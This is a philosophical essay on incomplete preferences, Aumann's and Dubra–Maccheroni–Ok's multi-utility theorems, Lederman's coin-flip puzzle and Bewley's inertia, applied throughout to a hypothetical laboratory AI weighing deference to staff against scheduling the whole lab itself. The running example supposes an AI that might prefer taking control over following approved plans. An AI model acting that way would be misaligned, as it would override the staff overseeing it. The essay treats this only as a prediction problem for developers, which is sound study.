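# Incomplete Preferences and Parity as Models of Indeterminate AI Motivation

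## Preference, indifference and the absence of a ranking

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for at least one pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. Economists and philosophers have studied such agents since the 1950s, mostly with humans in mind. Their theories bear on whether there is already a fact about what an AI system prefers when it meets a kind of option it has never been able to choose.

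For most options, developers could find out what a system would choose by offering it the choice and watching. This is a poor method when an option would give the system control over equipment, money or other people's work, because the trial would be the event they wanted to assess beforehand. They have to predict the choice from the system's earlier behavior, and if that behavior doesn't show what it would choose, they have no basis for a confident prediction.

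Suppose an AI runs a laboratory and has only ever followed plans that the human staff approved. A change in its permissions now lets it schedule the whole laboratory itself. Following approved plans (option K) scores high on deference to the staff, and doing its own scheduling (option N) scores high on results. The AI's record shows that it cares about both, but it has never had to give up deference to get results.

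### Four attitudes to a pair of options

Decision theorists usually start from a single relation, weak preference. The AI weakly prefers K to N if, by its own lights, K is at least as good as N. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives strict preference and indifference from this relation. The same relation can be used to define a third attitude, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson calls a preferential gap in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Which of these attitudes the AI has depends on whether it weakly prefers K to N and whether it weakly prefers N to K.

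| Does the AI weakly prefer K to N? | Does it weakly prefer N to K? | Its attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for K |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for N |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | Preferential gap |

Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers the first to the second or the second to the first. Transitivity is the axiom that an agent who weakly prefers A to B, and B to C, also weakly prefers A to C. An agent can satisfy transitivity and still leave some pairs of options unranked.

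Many gaps in an agent's preferences are harmless. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a person who must choose one of five objects, and who knows that she prefers the first to all the others, does not need to rank the other four. Similarly, the laboratory AI did not need to rank K and N while nobody offered it N. The entry also distinguishes gaps that an agent could close in exactly one way, for instance by learning more or reflecting longer, from gaps that it could close in several ways or not at all. Only the first kind has an answer to discover. Distinguishing a missing preference from one that is merely unknown or vague is a large, separate problem.

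### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Completeness owes much of its standing to a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out four axioms:

- **Completeness**, as above.
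- **Transitivity**, as above.
- **Continuity**: if the agent ranks B between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good, to the agent, as B.
- **Independence**: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. The preferences determine these numbers except for the choice of zero and unit, which is arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

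A holiday example from the same entry shows how utilities are assigned. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The example sets the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. To find the utility of Bangkok, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she becomes indifferent when that chance is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

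The procedure works only if there is a single tipping point. A traveller with a gap in her preferences might prefer Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is below 60 per cent, prefer the lottery when that chance is above 85 per cent, and have no preference in between. Within that range, slightly better odds still leave her without a preference. No single utility for Bangkok represents her preferences, although a set of utility functions might.

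The theorem runs in both directions, so an agent with even one gap in its preferences falls outside it. The axiom at issue is therefore completeness, which also looks the least like a requirement of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that many philosophers deny that a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. They hold that rationality governs the judgments an agent has and does not oblige it to have one about everything. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill its gaps without breaking the other rules. Money-pump arguments, according to which an agent with gaps can end up paying for something it could have kept for free, are meant to restore the stronger requirement. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were themselves fairly cautious about completeness.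 *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2018) reproduces a passage in which they ask the reader to accept "for the moment" the picture of an individual with a clear preference between any two events.

Giving up completeness can create problems for the theory's other axioms. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, independence conflicts with another plausible principle. Roughly, the principle is that an agent should not prefer one gamble to another unless it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

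### The sweetening test

Indifference and a preferential gap are easy to confuse, since in both cases the agent has no strict preference. Gustafsson points out that if we take an agent with complete preferences and relabel all its indifferences as gaps, the agent becomes no easier to exploit. The distinction matters only if it affects how the agent responds to options, and it does so when an option changes slightly. A sweetening makes an option slightly better by the agent's own standards, and a souring makes it slightly worse. Any sweetening or souring of one option gives an indifferent agent a strict preference, whereas an agent with a preferential gap still lacks one after some sweetenings and some sourings.

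The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts the standard everyday example, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better to her. Suppose the legal career then comes with a slightly higher salary. She prefers it to the same career at the original salary, so if she had been indifferent between law and music, she would now have to prefer the better-paid legal career to music. But she still prefers neither, so she had a preferential gap between law and music rather than indifference. If she had been choosing between two law firms with matching offers, the same increase from one of them would have decided her choice.

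Leonard Savage hinted at this reasoning in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ruth Chang later named it the small improvement argument. Raz's version concerns which career is better, whereas the question about the AI concerns what an agent prefers. Van Hees and colleagues (2024) describe how the same steps, applied to an agent's preferences, lead to the conclusion that weak preference is incomplete.

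The test relies on transitivity, but the transitivity of indifference looks doubtful in some familiar cases. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, a drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups but can taste the difference between the first and the last. The would-be clarinettist's hesitation may likewise come from coarse discrimination. If she registers a difference in value only above some fixed size, law could lie just below music and better-paid law just above it, each too close to music for her to notice the difference, even though she can tell the two law careers apart.

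A second rise can test whether a fixed threshold explains her indecision. If each rise is large enough for her to notice by itself, two of them improve the legal career by more than twice the threshold. Music was at most one threshold away from law's starting point, so she should now prefer law. If she is still undecided, a fixed threshold does not explain why. A salary ten times as large may well decide it, but that is no objection, since a gap has to survive only some sweetenings. Gustafsson stipulates that one may as well treat a supposed gap as indifference if every souring would break it.

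### Picking without ranking

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) records a quick defence of completeness in the words "people, in the end, make choices". The laboratory AI will also make a choice when the week begins. It will either send its plan to the staff or draw up the schedule itself, and even doing nothing would be a kind of choice.

An AI can choose between two options, K and N, without ranking them. If it has a preference gap between them, it can follow the rule of maximality, which permits any option unless the agent strictly prefers an available alternative. The rule permits both K and N, so something else has to decide between them, perhaps the order in which the options appear, the wording of an instruction or a random number. If the AI picks N, an observer who concludes that it prefers N has mistaken the effect of the tie-breaker for a preference.

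One can define preference so that an agent never lacks a ranking. On the revealed-preference approach, popular among economists, to prefer something is to choose it or be disposed to choose it. The simplest version counts X as at least as good as Y whenever the agent chooses X from some set that also contains Y. If the agent makes a choice from every set of options, its preferences are therefore complete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entries on preferences and decision theory both note. This definition guarantees that the agent ranks K and N, but not that it would rank them the same way tomorrow.

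According to *Constructive Decision Theory*, Savage had trouble separating indifference from incompleteness and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". No agent strictly prefers each of two options to the other, so this relation is automatically complete. Incomplete preferences then show up as a failure of transitivity. Raz's chooser does not prefer better-paid law to music, or music to law at the original salary. Transitivity would imply that the chooser does not prefer better-paid law to law at the original salary, but the chooser clearly does.

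Amos Tversky observed, in a passage that Cailloux and Destercke quote, that people who face the same pair of options repeatedly often choose differently on different occasions, with no sign that their tastes have changed. Such choices could reflect indifference, no ranking between the options, or a definite preference plus some noise, so observing more of them is of limited help in distinguishing these explanations.

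The preferences people express also depend on how an experimenter asks the question. In one study that Cailloux and Destercke describe, people considered two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose between them, 48 per cent chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up in only 12 per cent of cases. Cailloux and Destercke take reversals like this as evidence that people often have no clear preference to uncover. That inference may be slightly hasty, since some participants could have had a definite preference and expressed it badly in one of the two formats. Even so, one choice in one format is weak evidence that a person has a ranking.

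They also mention a different sort of evidence, which Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed: count a gap whenever someone will pay a small price to postpone the decision. An indifferent agent has no obvious reason to pay. (An agent that expects to learn something useful in the meantime does, so this test needs care as well.)

Forced choices also enter AI systems through training. Developers commonly align a system with human values by training it on records of which of two answers a person preferred. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the people who supply these records must generally state a preference and cannot answer that the two are incomparable, and concludes that the procedure is "flawed from the start". The objection to the data seems right, because the records don't distinguish a considered judgment from an arbitrary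 pick. But a system trained on such data may still have gaps in its preferences, and those gaps may not match any person's.

Some philosophers doubt that machines have preferences at all. They hold that preferences are states of mind and that machines merely behave in ways we can describe as choice. Functionalists identify a preference by the role it plays in evaluating options and producing action, so on their view an AI can have preferences if something in it plays that role. The functionalist view is the most useful for the laboratory case because it turns the opening question into whether anything in the AI would steer it towards K, or towards N, across different wordings and tie-breakers, and it allows the answer to be no.

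In principle, the sweetening test could help show whether the AI is indifferent between N and K or has no ranking of them. The developers would improve N slightly, so that self-scheduling yields one more finished experiment a week, and see whether an AI that previously had no strict preference now reliably chooses N. But this means offering N, and more than once, which the developers hoped to avoid. They can instead pose the choice as a hypothetical and hope that the AI's answers match what it would do, or they can look at its record under K, where the staff's approval never varied.

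## Aumann's utility theory and sets of utility functions

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the game theorist Robert Aumann worked out how much of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory still holds if an agent may leave some options unranked. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms. People violate other axioms too, but completeness was the one he found hard to accept even as an ideal.

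His doubts came from several kinds of case. Some choices are hypothetical ones that a person will never face, and she may feel that she has no honest answer. Others are too complicated for her to have any intuition about. She may also have firm preferences in some cases but not in the cases between them. Aumann imagined someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea. With the chances reversed she prefers the lottery, but she won't say at what point in between her preference changes. Aumann doubted that rationality requires her to name an exact point.

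The laboratory AI's choice between following approved plans (K) and doing its own scheduling (N) was hypothetical in this way until its permissions changed. The change made the choice real but did not by itself give the AI a ranking of K and N.

### A utility function that works in one direction

Aumann found that an agent with gaps in her preferences still has a utility function if she satisfies the remaining axioms, at least when the number of basic outcomes is finite. The utility of a lottery is still the expected utility of its outcomes. If she strictly prefers X to Y, then X has the higher utility, and if she is indifferent, they have the same utility. But we can't infer her preferences from the utilities, because X can have the higher utility even when she doesn't prefer it. Any single utility function has this limitation, since two utilities must be either equal or unequal, with one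 higher, while she may neither prefer one option to the other nor be indifferent between them.

If we assign the cocoa drinker a utility of 0 for coffee and 1 for tea, her two firm preferences require her utility for cocoa to be strictly between 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose she has no other preferences that would narrow this range. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of tea then has a higher utility than cocoa if we put cocoa at 0.5, but a lower one if we put cocoa at 0.7. Each of these utility functions is consistent with all her preferences, but each also ranks the lottery against the cocoa, although she has no preference between them.

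In a later correction to the paper, Aumann (1964) reported that Theorem B is false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions defines the agent's preferences, or under stronger versions of the paper's Archimedean assumption, which, roughly, prevents any outcome from being infinitely better than another. Theorem C needed a corresponding change. In 2019, Aumann added a one-page note, *Another Corrigendum to "Utility Theory Without the Completeness Axiom"*, which the Econometric Society's *Online Comments* page describes as correcting "a minor error".

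### The expected multi-utility theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already suggested a different approach without developing it. They wrote that a theory without completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", in which each option has several scores. Aumann remarked that it was not clear to him how to work this out. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later worked it out in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004). A version with the same title and abstract had circulated two years earlier under the name Manolo (2002).

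Their theorem concerns lotteries over a set of prizes that is compact, a technical condition that any finite list of outcomes meets. Weak preference has to be transitive, and the agent has to regard every lottery as at least as good as itself. Two further axioms do the rest:

- **Independence**, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
- **Continuity**: if a series of lotteries approaches a lottery p, another series approaches a lottery q, and the agent weakly prefers each lottery in the series for p to its counterpart in the series for q, then she weakly prefers p to q.

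The continuity axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires an exact point of indifference, which the cocoa drinker lacks. This version requires only that her preferences do not vanish at a limit.

An agent satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

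Here p ≽ q means that the agent weakly prefers p to q, and E_p(u) is the expected utility of p according to the function u. This is a multi-utility representation. The agent strictly prefers p to q if p's expected utility is at least as high as q's on every function and higher on at least one. She is indifferent if p and q tie on every function, and she has a preferential gap if p is higher on one function and q is higher on another. Suppose the cocoa drinker prefers cocoa to a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of tea or less, prefers the gamble if the chance is 70 per cent or more, and has a preferential gap in between. Two functions then fully represent these preferences, one with cocoa at 0.3 and one with cocoa at 0.7.

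Independence does most of the work in the theorem. It implies that an agent's preference between two lotteries depends only on the difference between them, that is, on which outcomes gain probability and which lose it. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, proves for finite lists of outcomes that the changes an agent finds acceptable form a cone. If she accepts a change, she accepts any multiple of it, and if she accepts two changes, she accepts their sum. A utility function corresponds to a flat surface with the whole cone on one side of it. A complete ranking widens the cone until it fills half of the space, which leaves room for only one such surface and hence one function. (Nau also treats gaps that come from unsettled beliefs about probabilities, which Aumann and Dubra and colleagues set aside.)

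A set of utility functions is unique in a weaker sense than von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. One can rescale a function by a positive number, add a constant to it, or add to the set a sum of functions already there, and the set will still represent the same preferences. Including the sum makes no difference because if every function in it ranks one option at least as high as another, so does the sum. Dubra and colleagues proved that these are essentially the only changes that preserve the preferences. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they become identical after one adds to each set all the functions that can be produced in these ways, together with their limits. Sets of different sizes can therefore represent the same preferences, so there is little point in asking how many utility functions an agent has.

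Summing also turns the set back into a single function of Aumann's kind. Manolo's version adds up functions from the set, with rapidly shrinking weights if there are infinitely many. The total is higher for whichever option the agent prefers, as Aumann wanted. With the stronger continuity axiom, this works even for some infinite sets of prizes, a case Aumann had been pessimistic about. But the separate functions cannot be recovered from their total, so the total does not preserve the gaps in the agent's preferences, which are disagreements among those functions.

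Someone who only needs an acceptable choice can maximise the total, because the option with the highest total is always one that maximality permits. But predicting the agent requires knowing every option that maximality permits, which the complete set of functions identifies.

### Two utility functions for the laboratory AI

Suppose the laboratory AI scores its options on results and on deference to the staff. N scores 10 on results and 2 on deference, and K scores 2 and 10. The numbers are invented, and so are the two utility functions that represent its preferences:

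u1 = 0.8 × results + 0.2 × deference

u2 = 0.2 × results + 0.8 × deference

| Option | Results | Deference | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| N | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| N with slightly better results | 11 | 2 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| N with far better results | 34 | 2 | 27.6 | 8.4 |

N scores higher on u1 and K scores higher on u2, so the AI has a gap between them. The gap remains if N's results rise from 10 to 11. On u2, one point of deference is worth four points of results. N is eight points behind K on deference, so it needs 32 more points of results than K to tie on u2. It reaches that level at 34, and since N is far ahead on u1, the AI strictly prefers N from there on.

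Because two linear functions define these preferences, they belong to the class for which Aumann's corrected Theorem B holds. Any weighted average of u1 and u2 with both weights positive gives a single function of Aumann's kind. With a weight of 0.6 on results and 0.4 on deference, N scores 6.8 and K scores 5.2, and swapping the weights swaps the scores. Equal weights give both options 6, which looks like indifference, but adding one point of results to N would then put it ahead and suggest a preference that the AI does not have.

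Developers who fitted a single utility function to the AI's record could have ended up with any of these weightings. Each would agree with every preference the AI has, so their forecast of the AI's choice between N and K would depend on which one the fitting procedure happened to select. If they had the whole set, they would know that the AI's preferences alone don't predict this choice and that they would have to look at whatever breaks ties.

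The example also shows how far the set can change without changing the AI's preferences. Adding a function that weights results and deference equally makes no difference, because it is the average of u1 and u2. The preferences do change if the added function puts a weight of 0.9 on results and 0.1 on deference. If K had a deference score of 34, it would tie with N on u1 and beat it on u2, so the original AI would strictly prefer K. On the added function, this version of K scores 5.2 and N scores 9.2, so the preference becomes a gap.

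u1 and u2 can represent the preferences of two people who must agree. Manolo mentions coalitions as a reason to study incomplete preferences, because a group whose members have different objectives may rank one option above another only when all of them do. The formula is the same if the functions instead describe vagueness, or uncertainty about a ranking that the AI already has.

### A coin flip between unranked options

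The model has a problem when chance is involved, because the AI can strictly prefer a gamble to an option without preferring either of the gamble's outcomes to that option. Suppose there is also a compromise, in which the AI schedules routine experiments and the staff approve the rest. It scores 5 on results and 5 on deference, and therefore 5 on both utility functions. N scores 8.4 and 3.6 on these functions, and K scores 3.6 and 8.4, so the AI has no preference between the compromise and either of them. But if a fair coin decides between N and K, the flip has an expected utility of 6 on each function, so the AI strictly prefers the flip to the compromise.

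Moving from the compromise to N gains five points of results and loses three of deference, while moving to K gains five points of deference and loses three of results. The AI prefers neither change to staying at the compromise, but it does prefer their average, which gains one point on both. If an expected-utility maximiser with complete preferences preferred neither of two changes to staying where it is, it could not prefer their average.

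The philosopher Harvey Lederman (2023) illustrates the problem in *Of marbles and matchsticks* with Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and likes both. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. A coin flip between the two trades gains her, on average, one marble and one matchstick. She would gladly take one of each for free, so she has a reason to prefer the flip to keeping what she has. But she will end up with one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has. If she does not care about coin flips as such, it is hard to see what could explain her preference for this one.

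Lederman makes the oddity clearer by changing Mira's options. When she can choose either trade or keep her current holdings, she has no preference among the three. But when she can choose only between her holdings and a coin flip over the trades, she must prefer the flip. This violates negative dominance, his name for the principle that anyone who prefers a gamble to an alternative must prefer some outcome of the gamble to some outcome of the alternative.

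An agent could reasonably treat two gambles differently even if they have the same average, so Mira need not value a gamble at its average. A flip between N and K averages (6, 6), as does a flip between (10, 10) and (2, 2), but only in the first do high results always come with low deference. Lederman finds this objection convincing, but he derives the same preference from weaker assumptions. Mira values each additional marble as much as the last, and likewise each matchstick, and she is neutral about risk. He therefore assumes that a gamble is worth its average to her when one of the two quantities stays fixed. His only other assumption is independence.

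The derivation uses a four-sided die. Each pair of numbers gives the change in her matchsticks and then the change in her marbles.

| Die shows | Original game | Improved game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 4 | (0, −4) | (4, −4) |

In the original game, rolls of 1 and 2 make up an even bet on matchsticks, and rolls of 3 and 4 make up an even bet on marbles. Mira is indifferent between each bet and her current holdings, so by independence she is also indifferent between the whole game and her holdings. The improved game adds four marbles to one of the losses and four matchsticks to the other, so she must prefer it to her holdings.

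The rolls of the improved game can also be paired differently. Rolls of 2 and 3 both bring four marbles and cost her two matchsticks on average, which makes them as good to her as one of the trades. Rolls of 1 and 4 both bring four matchsticks and cost two marbles on average, which matches the other trade. By independence, the improved game is exactly as good to her as a coin flip between the trades, so she must prefer the flip to her holdings. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* derives the same conflict from premises that allow Mira to dislike risk and to value each additional marble less.

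An older puzzle, by the philosopher Caspar Hare, looks similar but is easier to answer. In the laboratory case, one gamble yields N on heads and K on tails. A rival gamble yields a slightly improved K on heads and a slightly improved N on tails. However the coin lands, the AI has no preference between the two gambles' outcomes, and some philosophers conclude that it may choose either gamble. But the rival gamble offers the same chances of improved versions of N and K. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the AI should therefore choose the rival gamble, and Lederman agrees. The set of utility functions supports the same choice, since with improvements of one point the rival gamble scores 6.5 on both functions and the original scores 6. Their reasoning does not apply to the flip between N and K, because neither N nor K is an improved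 version of the compromise.

### Whether to give up independence

All the standard representations by sets of expected utilities satisfy independence. Anyone who uses one, and who makes utility linear in each quantity, has to accept the preference for the flip. There are good reasons to accept it, since independence is plausible in its own right and gives a theory simple enough to calculate with. Lederman objects that the agent must then value something about the gamble beyond the merits of its possible outcomes, and he asks why rationality should require that.

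He offers one explanation that works in some cases. Suppose the right weight on results lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8 and no fact settles where. The flip scores 6 and the compromise scores 5 at every weight in that range, so the flip is definitely better. At least one of N and K also scores 6 or more at every weight, but which one does so depends on the weight, so neither is definitely better than the compromise. An AI that prefers whatever is definitely better will prefer the flip, and there is nothing strange about that. This seems a good defence for gaps that come from an unsettled weighting, but it does not help someone who thinks that N and K are simply unranked, with no underlying ranking that depends on the weights.

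In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) find a related conflict in ethics. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if the artist's life is slightly improved. In one lottery, a fair coin decides which of two people becomes the artist and which the banker. In a second lottery, both get the improved artist's life on heads and both become bankers on tails. It seems that no outcome of either lottery is better than any outcome of the other. But the second lottery looks better for each person, because it gives them the same chance of being a banker and an even chance of the improved artist's life instead of the ordinary one.

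Tarsney and colleagues use the case to argue against incomparability, but they grant that the most natural way to keep it is to give up negative dominance. The analogy with the laboratory is imperfect, because results and deference are not people with prospects of their own. Lederman makes the same point about dimensions of value in general.

He also explores keeping negative dominance and weakening independence instead. In this alternative theory, a gamble is worth its average only if the agent can rank all its outcomes. The AI would still prefer a flip between (10, 10) and (2, 2) to the compromise, but it would not have to prefer a flip between N and K. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that this rule is consistent with negative dominance and with always preferring better chances of better outcomes. The proof covers an agent who weakly prefers one option to another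 only if it is at least as good on every dimension.

This theory also has awkward consequences. Mira is indifferent between her holdings and each half of the original die game, but not between her holdings and the whole game. People who violate independence often do so to secure a decent minimum, and Lederman cannot see how that motive would apply here. He also has no formula for the resulting preferences that is as simple as the multi-utility one.

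Independence and negative dominance can even be kept together if the set includes stranger utility functions. One such function assigns 1 to an option that scores at least 5 on both results and deference, and 0 to any other option. The compromise gets 1, while N, K and any flip between them get 0. With enough functions of this sort in the set, the AI no longer prefers the flip to the compromise. But it also loses preferences that it ought to have. With deference fixed at 5, for example, the AI has no preference between 5 points of results for certain and an even chance of 4 or 100, because the certain option scores higher on the all-or-nothing function. This happens even though the options differ only in the amount of one good.

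The remaining response is that rational preferences must be complete after all, which Lederman calls the "nuclear option". The puzzle is some evidence for this view, since complete preferences never produce the conflict. The evidence is not very strong, because at least two consistent theories allow gaps in preferences, each with a surprising consequence that its supporters could come to accept.

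Under a different rule, which Isaac Levi proposed in a setting that Lederman adapts, an agent may choose an option only if it is best according to at least one of its value functions. When N, K and the compromise are all available, N is best on u1 and K is best on u2, so the AI must reject the compromise. This might make it less surprising that the AI must also reject the compromise in favour of a coin flip. Lederman objects that the same rule permits the compromise against N alone and against K alone, and he sees no reason why it should become impermissible when both are available.

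An AI that can generate random numbers has a partial answer to him. Whenever N, K and the compromise are all available, the AI can also flip a coin between N and K. It strictly prefers the flip to the compromise, so maximality also rules out the compromise. The answer is only partial because the AI still has to act after the coin lands. If the compromise is still available then, the AI has no preference between it and whichever of N and K the coin selected.

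## Bewley on uncertain beliefs and the status quo

The laboratory AI's gap between following approved plans (K) and doing its own scheduling (N) has so far come from its tastes. It knew what each option would bring but had not settled how much weight to give results against deference. An agent can also lack a ranking because it does not know what an option will bring. A doctor may be clear about the value of a recovery and still be unable to rank an established drug against an experimental one, because nobody knows how often the new drug works.

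The economist Truman Bewley proposed a theory of such cases in *Knightian Decision Theory*, which first circulated in 1986. The title refers to Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the agent knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where it does not.

### Agreement among probabilities

Decision theorists use the word "act" for an option whose outcome may depend on which state of the world is the actual one. Bewley's agent has a single utility function u, so it can rank any two sure outcomes. Its beliefs, however, form a set C of probability distributions over the states, and it prefers act f to act g if and only if

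E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] for every p in C.

If C contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. If C contains more than one, the agent has a preference between two options only when their expected utilities rank them the same way under every distribution in C. The formula resembles the multi-utility representation in the previous section, but here the agent has several probability distributions and one utility function.

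In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) give axioms for a version of the rule that uses weak preference. Weak preference must be transitive, continuous and independent, and an act that is at least as good as another in every state must be at least as good overall. The agent must also be able to rank all sure outcomes and all lotteries with known probabilities. Given these axioms, a set of probabilities represents the agent's preferences, and only one such set contains all averages and limits of its members.

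Suppose an act pays 10 if some event happens and loses 5 if it does not, and the alternative is 0 for certain. Utility equals the amount gained or lost. If the event has probability p, the act has an expected value of 15p − 5, so it breaks even at p = 1/3. An agent whose probabilities run from 0.3 to 0.6 puts the expected value anywhere from −0.5 to 4. The act is better than 0 at some of these probabilities and worse at others, so the agent has a preferential gap.

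The gap remains after a small sweetening. Adding 0.4 to both payoffs moves the range to between −0.1 and 4.4, which still includes negative values, whereas adding 0.6 makes every value positive. Adding exactly 0.5 makes the act's value 0 at the lowest probability and positive at all the others. The agent then has no preference under Bewley's formula, but strictly prefers the act under the weak version.

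### Inertia

When the agent has no ranking between two options, its set of probabilities does not determine which it will choose. Bewley therefore assumes inertia, meaning that the agent has a status quo and leaves it only for something it strictly prefers. In the example, an agent that starts with 0 declines the act, while an agent that already holds the act keeps it rather than swapping it for 0, even if the two agents have identical beliefs and tastes.

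Inertia also affects prices. The agent at 0 would take on the act only if someone paid it more than 0.5, while the agent that holds the act would give it up only for more than 4. Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin (2017), in *Incomplete Variational Preferences*, use this difference to test whether preferences are complete. They compare what an agent would pay to move from its status quo to another act with what it would accept to move in the opposite direction. Under their axioms, the agent's preferences are complete if and only if the two measures match for every pair of acts.

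Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, found a substantial bias towards the status quo in experiments and in the health and retirement plans that faculty members chose. Incomplete preferences are only one possible explanation. Someone who had a definite ranking of the plans but disliked giving things up would behave in much the same way.

Inertia is a separate assumption because the axioms for the ranking do not mention a status quo. An agent with the same set of probabilities could toss a coin whenever it could not rank its options, and maximality would permit whatever the coin selected. *Knightian Decision Theory* appeared in a journal in 2002, and a review of the published version identifies the paper's central problem as making inertia precise and defending its rationality. Its rationality needs defending because an inertial agent may refuse each of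 two trades that would together leave it better off.

### Which gaps evidence can close

Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, distinguish "indecisiveness in beliefs" from "indecisiveness in tastes". Bewley's model describes the first. They model the second as an agent with one probability distribution and several utility functions. They prove that, given independence and continuity, preferences satisfy a partial form of completeness exactly when they fit at least one of the two models.

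Evidence about the world can remove indecision that comes from uncertain beliefs. If the agent in the example learns that the event's probability is at least 0.35, the act is worth at least 0.25 and the agent prefers it. If it learns that the probability is at most 0.32, it prefers 0. But even a much narrower range of probabilities, such as 0.32 to 0.35, leaves the agent undecided if it still includes one third.

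People can be undecided in their tastes even when they have nothing left to find out. Gilboa and colleagues describe a diner in a restaurant she knows well who has no real doubt about the quality of the steak or the lobster but cannot decide between them. They contrast her with someone who must rent either a small car that is easy to park or a larger one that is better for long trips. This choice is hard partly because the driver is unsure of her travel plans, so settling those plans might settle the choice, even though it looks like a matter of taste. Gilboa and colleagues concede that the diner's problem could in principle also be described as uncertainty, about which dish will give her more well-being, and that such a redescription is always possible, but they find it unintuitive in her case.

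The laboratory AI could have both kinds of gap. It may not know how many experiments its own schedule would complete, and it may have no settled view of how many experiments are worth a given loss of deference. Developers could reduce the first gap with simulations or records from other laboratories, but those data would not determine how the AI should weigh experiments against deference.

An agent may also need more evidence when the stakes are higher. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, imagines an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. Nine of the fifteen balls drawn so far were black. One bet wins $15 if the next ball is black and loses $10 if it is white, so it is favourable if more than 40 per cent of the balls are black. A second bet on the same draw wins $1.5 million or loses $1 million. Hill thinks a reasonable person could accept the small bet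 on this evidence and have no preference about the large one. If her utility is linear in money, independence rules this out, since the large bet is the small one multiplied by 100,000. Hill therefore weakens independence and lets the agent use more of its probabilities as the stakes rise.

This amendment seems sensible for the laboratory case. An AI that readily schedules one afternoon by itself may have no preference about scheduling the whole laboratory, even if it has the same evidence about its abilities for both tasks.

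### From an incomplete ranking to a complete rule

An uncertain agent could also judge each act by its worst expected value over the set. It then values the act in the example at −0.5 and picks 0 wherever it starts. If we only offer the act to agents that have 0, we cannot distinguish this cautious agent from an inertial one, because both decline. But if each already holds the act and we offer 0 in exchange, the cautious agent accepts and the inertial agent refuses.

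Gilboa and colleagues derive the cautious rule from an incomplete ranking. They describe a decision maker with two preference relations. The first contains the preferences that she could convince any reasonable person to share, given her goals, and it may have gaps. The second contains the choices that nobody could convince her were wrong, and it must be complete because in the end she has to decide. Each relation satisfies some axioms of its own, and two further conditions connect them:

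- **Consistency**: if the first relation ranks f at least as high as g, so does the second.
- **Caution**: if the first relation does not rank an uncertain act at least as high as a sure option, the second ranks the sure option at least as high as the act.

They prove that the axioms hold if and only if a single set of probabilities represents both relations. The first relation requires all the probabilities to agree, and the second compares worst cases.

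Gilboa and colleagues regard consistency as fundamental but call caution "quite extreme". Suppose an act pays 1 in every state except one, where it loses a tiny amount, and the decision maker knows nothing about which state is actual. Caution requires her to choose a guaranteed 0 over this act.

She could complete the ranking in other ways without violating consistency. For example, she could judge each act by its worst case over a smaller set of probabilities. If she used only those from 0.4 to 0.5, she would value our original act at 1 and take it. She could also pick one probability from the set and maximise expected utility, taking the act if that probability is above one third and declining it if it is below.

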